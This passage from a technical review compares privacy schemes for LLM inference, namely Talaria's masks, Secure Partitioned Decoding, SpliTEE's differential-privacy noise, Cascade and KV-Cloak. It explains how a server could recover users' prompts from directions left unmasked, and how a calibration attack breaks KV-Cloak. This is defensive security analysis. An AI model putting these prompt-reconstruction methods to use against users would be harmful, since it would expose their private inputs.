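*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* reports that this leaves the model's output unchanged and protects both prompts and answers. The strongest attack in its tests was a classifier that guesses each token from the data in the first attention layer. The attacker trained it on 80% of each of four datasets and attacked prompts from the remaining 20%. A gradient-based attack did even worse against the masks, recovering 0.45% of the tokens in a set of image descriptions.

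However, $M_{pub}$ has only $m$ rows, where $m$ is smaller than the length $d$ of a hidden state. This is deliberate, because with $d$ independent rows the user's side could calculate the provider's weights from $M_{pub}$ and $R_{pub}$. But with fewer than $d$ rows, the mask cannot cover every direction, and the server has $M_{pub}$, so it can calculate which directions are left exposed.

Let the three tokens from the earlier examples be $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$ and $c = (1,1)$, and let $M_{pub}$ be the single row $(1,1)$. The mask then adds the same random number to both entries of a token's vector. The server can cancel this number by subtracting the second entry from the first, which leaves 1 for $a$, $-1$ for $b$ and 0 for $c$, so it can identify every token however large the random numbers are.

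In a real model, the server can calculate $d - m$ unmasked numbers for each token this way. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* acknowledges this gap as a trade-off between protecting the prompt and protecting the weights, and evaluates its effect separately. The paper's proof that a wide enough mask hides the input almost perfectly applies to masks that cover all directions, but Talaria's masks do not cover them all.

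The exposed numbers could be especially useful to an attacker because the server receives a separate masked vector for each prompt token. The server could compare the exposed part of each vector with the values for candidate tokens and recover the prompt in order, as Thomas and colleagues did with complete hidden states. The three attacks named in the paper do not use this method. Secure Partitioned Decoding does not give the server a separate vector for each prompt token.

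Choosing $m$ close to $d$ would reduce the leak but require more memory. With $d = 4096$ and $m = 4000$, the stored tables $R_{pub}$ would be about 98% as large as the weight matrices they replace. If each user's private process kept its own tables, the provider would again need nearly as much memory per user as a full model takes, which Gim and colleagues designed their system to avoid.

The paper tests Secure Partitioned Decoding as a competing method only on answer recovery, where the attack found about 97.5% of the tokens. This is expected because the server generates the answer in readable form. The paper states that the protocol protects prompts effectively but reports no measurement of this.

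### SpliTEE's removable noise

*SpliTEE* also hides the inputs to matrix multiplications and corrects the results inside the protected environment, but it chooses the noise according to *differential privacy*. In its basic form, this guarantees that switching from one input to another changes the probability of any given output by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The formula resembles the ratio rule for decoys, but the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a provider that considers two prompts equally likely before seeing a masked message can't consider one more than about 10% likelier than the other afterwards.

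A larger $\epsilon$ quickly weakens this guarantee. At $\epsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000. Privacy losses also add up across messages about the same prompt, so the relevant $\epsilon$ is the total over all layers and multiplications.

Rounding limits how large the noise can be. In bfloat16, numbers near 1,000 are four apart. If the secret value is 1.25 and the noise is 1,000, the sum rounds to 1,000, and subtracting the noise leaves zero. *SpliTEE* derives a limit on such errors and sets $\epsilon$ to keep them too small to affect the model's answers. Slalom, an earlier system, avoids the problem by converting the numbers to a finite set of values, where a random mask hides the input completely. The conversion makes the model less accurate.

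The researchers tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on a machine with Intel's protected hardware. Splitting the work was almost twice as fast as running the whole model in the protected environment, and up to 43% faster than Slalom. To attack this setup, they trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the outsourced inputs. When they trained it on noisy inputs, it recovered little more than the common tokens that two unrelated prompts would share.

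Gim and colleagues could not protect their private attention outputs with noise or a mask that has to be removed later. In Talaria and SpliTEE, the result returns to the protected side, which removes the mask. In Secure Partitioned Decoding, the server merges the private output with its own result and continues the calculation, so it would have to know the mask to remove it, and could then recover the output.

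Noise that is never removed would change the model's answer, but the aim is to keep the output exactly the same. According to *SpliTEE*, Dong and colleagues tried permanent noise on hidden states, and it reduced reconstruction only by substantially lowering quality. Such noise might also protect the prompt less than expected here, because the private cache never changes. An attacker who fits one prompt to hundreds of replies could therefore average out much of any independent noise.

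### Dividing the tokens and scrambling the cache

The figure of $10^{27}$ model runs for Cascade, which divides the prompt's tokens among several computers, is based on an attacker who tries candidates with little help from the surrounding text. Language is predictable, so an attacker who can read the words on both sides of a gap might need far fewer guesses.

In Cascade, each computer needs attention results that depend on the other computers' tokens to process its own. It therefore learns something about the hidden text from weighted averages, much as the server does in Secure Partitioned Decoding. The calculation for token matching doesn't cover an attacker who fits the missing tokens to those averages. This attacker would have fewer unknown tokens to recover than the server in Secure Partitioned Decoding, and would know some of their neighbours.

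KV-Cloak resisted Luo and colleagues' own three attacks, but *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026) broke it with a calibration attack that learns to undo its mixing. This attack does not directly apply to the other defences. Talaria draws new random numbers for each generation step, so learning one mask would not reveal the next, and decoys involve no mixing. The attack also needs a separate cache entry for every token, which attention outputs do not provide.

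For Secure Partitioned Decoding, the result matters mainly if an operator runs short of protected memory and moves private caches to ordinary memory under KV-Cloak. The server could then recover the prompt's words without the attention outputs.
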